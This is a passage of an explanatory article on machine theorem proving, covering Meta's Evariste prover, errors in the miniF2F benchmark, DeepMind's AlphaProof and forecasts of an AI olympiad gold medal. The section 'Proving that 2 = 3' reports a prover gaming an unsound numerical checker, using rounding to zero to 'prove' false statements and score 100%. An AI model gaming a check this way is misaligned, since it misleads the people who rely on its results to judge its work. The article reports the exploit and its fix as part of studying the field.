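The first term can't be negative, and the second is always positive because b > c > d. No numbers satisfy the conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true and has nothing to do with primes. In the original problem, b + d − a can be negative, so the two terms can cancel.

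Evariste's proof ends by proving a strict inequality with `nlinarith`, the tactic for nonlinear inequalities. Lean correctly accepted the proof because it is valid for the statement as written. Lample and colleagues disclosed the error in the statement and noted that the proof fails on the corrected version.

#### How far from the IMO?

Evariste's developers didn't think it was close to competing. Timothée Lacroix, one of the paper's authors, wrote in Rute's thread in May that the gap to "truly 'insightful' imo proofs in lean" was still quite large. In Sid's thread in November, Myers estimated that an existing AI had perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of solving a new algebra or number theory problem set as problem 1 or 4, normally the easiest. Albert Jiang, whom Meta AI had credited as a contributor, thought machines might be ready to enter in two years.

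### Errors in miniF2F

Other problems besides the 2001 one also needed corrections. Jiang reported in the same thread that he and others had made about 40 fixes to the original formal statements of the benchmark's 488 problems, and that he had found about five wrong names. Meta hosted the corrected version, but earlier papers had all used the original, so their scores weren't comparable with scores on the new version.

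Eric Wieser, another participant, opened the corrected version and looked for the first problem with an inequality in its conclusion. That problem didn't match the olympiad question it was named after. Jiang thought it belonged to a different question from the same year and added that the formalization of that question wasn't quite perfect either.

Lacroix wrote that his team was "completely unqualified" to write formal statements faithful to the difficulty of real IMO problems, and that many of the existing problems were already too hard for its systems. Later that day, Myers proposed adding "easy mode" to the names of problems that reveal an answer competitors would have to find.

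Later reviews found more errors. Google DeepMind's Lean 4 version of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark removes all known false statements and strengthens many others to match the English versions of the problems.

In a 2025 audit, Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. To measure their effect, they tested systems that had to read each problem in English, formalize it and prove it, with credit only if the result matched the original question. The best combination of formalizer and prover scored about 36%, although the best published results for each stage separately were 97% for formalizing and 69% for proving.

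These errors can lower a score, since a false statement can't be proved, or raise it, since a weakened statement may be too easy. They affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between Evariste and GPT-f, because both provers were tested on the original statements.

### Proving that 2 = 3

An early version of Equations, Meta's simplified proving environment, had an unsound checker. It automatically accepted any goal without variables as proved if an approximate numerical calculation seemed to confirm it. Lample and colleagues found that the model could exploit this to prove any statement, which gave it a score of 100%.

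One of its false proofs starts from the goal 2 = 3. Two numbers are equal exactly when their exponentials are equal, so the rules allow the model to replace the goal with e² = e³. Repeating the step, changing the sign of both sides and taking exponentials once more gives

exp(−exp(e²)) = exp(−exp(e³))

Both sides are positive but so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so it accepted 0 = 0, which led it to accept 2 = 3.

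The other false proof derives 0 ≠ 0. The value of cos(π/2) is exactly 0, but the computer approximated it as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which was small enough for the checker to treat as zero. Taking the square root three times raises this to about 0.0094, which the checker counted as non-zero. Under a valid rule, if √A isn't zero, then A isn't either, so the model could work back to cos(π/2) ≠ 0 and then replace cos(π/2) with 0. Given 0 ≠ 0, the rule for cancelling a non-zero factor proves that any two numbers are equal, since both give 0 when multiplied by 0.

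The team fixed this by limiting automatic checks to rational numbers, which a computer can calculate exactly. Equations still proves 5 < (−3)² automatically, but proving e¹ < e² now requires a rule about exponentials. In Lean, the team ran the kernel after every tactic because tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs.

### What Meta released

Users could try the model before the November announcement. In *api suggestion vscode integration*, Lacroix (2022) invited people in September to connect the Lean extension for Visual Studio Code to a server he maintained. The extension sent the current goals to the server, which returned suggested tactics for single steps. Lacroix warned that the model specialized in miniF2F problems, that it had trained on an old version of Lean's library, and that users should expect "zero stability". Users did not get the model's weights or the full training system.

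In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Lample and colleagues promised to release the code for Equations and planned to make the trained model public. They expected the distributed training code to be hard to release because it depended on Meta's infrastructure. Chen (2022) asked about the code in late November in *Open source for `HyperTree` paper or `Equations`?*, and the archived thread has no reply.

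Some of the original code became available, but *Open HTPS*, an independent C++ reimplementation, describes it as "sadly non-functional". *Open HTPS* provides a working version of the search that works with different proof assistants, but users must supply their own models and connection to a proof assistant. It is unclear whether Meta ever released Evariste's weights.

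## 2023 to 2026: AlphaProof, later provers and the forecasts

In July 2024, less than two years after Meta announced that its prover had solved ten olympiad problems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's IMO. Like HTPS, AlphaProof is a Lean prover modelled on AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains how it works and cites HTPS for a similar treatment of subgoals. A year after AlphaProof's result, two language models reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary language. Few forecasters in 2022 had thought a gold medal likely so soon.

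### How AlphaProof handles subgoals

AlphaProof's search goes through the same three steps as HTPS and chooses tactics with a version of PUCT. The two differ when a tactic leaves several subgoals. HTPS follows all of them in one pass and multiplies their values to score the parent goal. AlphaProof follows one unproved subgoal per pass, favouring the one it rates hardest, and gives the parent goal the lowest of its subgoals' values.

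Lample and colleagues had decided against following one subgoal at a time because the search might neglect an impossible one. AlphaProof partly guards against this with a bonus in its rule for choosing subgoals. A subgoal's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows when the search visits the others, so the search eventually returns to a neglected subgoal.

The values themselves also mean different things. In HTPS, a goal's value is the estimated probability of proving it. AlphaProof's value V is minus the number of tactics still needed, counted along the longest branch of the proof. For use in PUCT, the search converts V to a number between 0 and 1, where γ is a constant below 1:

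Q = γ^(−V − 1)

A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1, so its Q is 1.

Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need five steps each, and another leaves one needing two steps and one needing eight. Counting the tactic itself, both proofs take 11 steps. But V counts only the steps along the longest branch, as a negative number, so it is −6 for the first tactic and −9 for the second. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, Q is 0.59 and 0.43, so AlphaProof's search favors the even split. Hubert and colleagues considered the total number of steps a more natural measure, but chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

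The drawback of AlphaProof's rule is that ten eight-step subgoals get the same value as a single one, whereas HTPS's product falls with every uncertain subgoal. Hubert and colleagues don't report a test comparing the two rules, so AlphaProof's higher scores are weak evidence of which is better.

AlphaProof also samples more tactics for promising goals as its search keeps returning to them. HTPS samples tactics for a goal only once and drops the goal if Lean rejects them all. AlphaProof draws another batch whenever n ≤ C × N^α, where n is the number of batches so far, N is the number of visits to the goal, and C and α are constants.

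### Eighty million statements

Evariste's only practice problems were library theorems and a few hundred exercises or competition problems. To get many more, DeepMind's team fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, including many versions of the same problem.

Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator succeeded 60% of the time on a single try. But a wrong translation is still a formal statement, and the training system randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. If the statement is false, AlphaProof can learn from a disproof, while Evariste, which searched only for proofs, would have kept failing.

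The system favours statements that AlphaProof hasn't tried yet or solves only some of the time, and allows a longer search after failures. It gives low priority to statements that AlphaProof always or never proves, and drops those that AlphaProof has disproved.

AlphaProof's policy learns from the tactics in finished proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero's learns from how often the search visited each move. Evariste's ablations had supported the same approach as AlphaProof's. But Evariste's critic also learned from goals that a search had visited often without settling them, while AlphaProof discards failed attempts.

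AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and producing the statements took another 100,000. Evariste's seven-day Lean run took 1,620 A100-days. AlphaProof therefore used roughly a hundred times as many chip-days, though the chips aren't equivalent.

### Training for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it receives the problem. Gemini writes variants of the target statement, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, then builds on the most promising ones to produce hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on both the variants and the target until it proves the target or runs out of budget.

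This resembles Evariste's training on the validation half of miniF2F, though Hubert and colleagues don't draw the comparison. In both cases, the prover learns from its own attempts at the statements it has to prove. However, Evariste's policy model learned new tactics only from finished proofs, so it learned none from a problem that no search could solve. AlphaProof's variants include easier related problems, so it can make progress on a target before it can solve it.

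Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The budgets below are averages per problem and exclude the main training.

| Budget per problem | miniF2F test (corrected) | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
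| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Evariste's 41.0% was on the original miniF2F, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but errors in the benchmark could explain only a small part of the large gap. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the past IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

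### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem from the 2024 IMO, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of gold.

Olympiad contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants for each problem it solved, and experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) disclosed the hand translation and the extra time.

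Unlike many miniF2F statements, the formal versions didn't include the answers that contestants had to find. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem that required one, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones with short searches. It disproved 99% of them for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

Joseph Myers was one of the two judges who gave the proofs full marks. Problem 1 was an algebra problem, and Myers had given the AI of November 2022 a 1% or 2% chance of solving a problem of that kind.

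### Later provers and the value of search

Other provers took longer to pull ahead of Evariste. Among the earlier results on the miniF2F test set that Hubert and colleagues selected, the best score from before the 2024 IMO is 43.4%, by InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B. In 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview reached 80.7% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9%.

Both of these two are large language models that write natural-language reasoning along with the whole formal proof, instead of searching for a proof one tactic at a time. Baldur, an earlier prover, had introduced generating whole proofs at once. A prover could therefore double Evariste's score without a learned tree search. But the newer provers also used much larger language models, so their scores don't establish that writing whole proofs is the better method.

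AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the Putnam problems with two TPU-minutes of search per problem, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 1.6% for Kimina-Prover Preview. AlphaProof was also trained differently, so its tree search may not be the reason for its higher score.

Results from within a single system are more informative. Increasing AlphaProof's search computation 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, raised its solve rate by 10.5 percentage points on the past IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. Training also reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search passes per problem, a level that early versions couldn't reach with far more passes. The 2026 prover by Wang and colleagues solved only two fewer miniF2F problems with its value estimates switched off.

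These results suggest that elaborate search matters less as the model improves, but none of them comes from a comparison of learned tree search and best-first search with the same model and budget.

### What researchers expected

Lample and colleagues concluded in 2022 that searching for proofs of the available statements would probably not produce enough training data in the long term, and that generating new theorems automatically would likely be a milestone. AlphaProof's use of translated statements fits that expectation, and its use of variants of a target problem fits it more directly.

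Timothée Lacroix sounded less hopeful in Rute's thread in May 2022. He wrote that "something amazing needs to happen" before provers could explore as efficiently as programs for two-player games. He added that his team had believed in OpenAI's curriculum of statements without proofs, but that statements alone didn't seem to be enough. AlphaProof's results suggest that part of the problem was having too few statements, since its main training also relied mostly on statements without proofs but used 80 million of them.

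In March 2023, Rute called progress in the field "incremental" and thought the field had not yet had its equivalent of AlexNet or AlphaFold, which had transformed image recognition and the prediction of protein structures. In November 2022, Albert Jiang had guessed that machines might be ready to enter the IMO in two years. AlphaProof's result came 20 months after his guess.

### Forecasts of an IMO gold medal

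The best-known forecast came out of an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They bet their reputations rather than money. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

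Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a longer wait, according to *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, a forum post from February 2022. Later that year, specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, answered the question in a tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports their answers.

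| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for an IMO gold |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | February 2022 | December 2032 |
| Metaculus's own weighting of forecasts | February 2022 | April 2035 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% by 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | at least 16% by 2025 |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% for the actual outcome |
| Domain experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% for the actual outcome |

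In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved the same five of the six IMO problems, just enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). OpenAI reported a score of 35 out of 42 in its announcement, which Willison quotes on his blog. Christiano conceded the bet.

Earlier in 2025, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market about the bet. In 2022 he had mainly worried that a more traditional prover such as GPT-f might win gold in a year with a low threshold. That nearly happened in 2024, when DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point without solving any combinatorics problems.

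Epoch AI warned against reading too much into the 2025 medals. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed.

#### Did HTPS change anyone's forecast?

There is no clear sign that HTPS changed the forecasts. Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Metaculus forecasters gave the figures above before the HTPS paper appeared. The tournament began soon afterwards, and its participants still considered a gold by 2025 very unlikely. Manifold's market page shows no price change beside a link to Meta AI's November 2022 announcement, but it shows a rise of 20 points beside a leaked report of DeepMind's 2024 result and 30 points beside the official announcement. This is weak evidence that Meta AI's announcement did not affect the forecasts either.

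HTPS was the example in another market, Manifold's *Will the first AI to get IMO gold tree-search the formal proof space?* At one point traders put the chance at 61%. The models that reached gold in 2025 instead wrote their proofs in natural language.

### From competitions to research mathematics

In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues called research mathematics a considerable further step because it involves developing new concepts as well as solving problems with known ones. Training on variants had worked well on competition problems, which draw on a fixed set of concepts, but they left open how well it would work for research. They also thought that most academic groups probably could not train at AlphaProof's scale.
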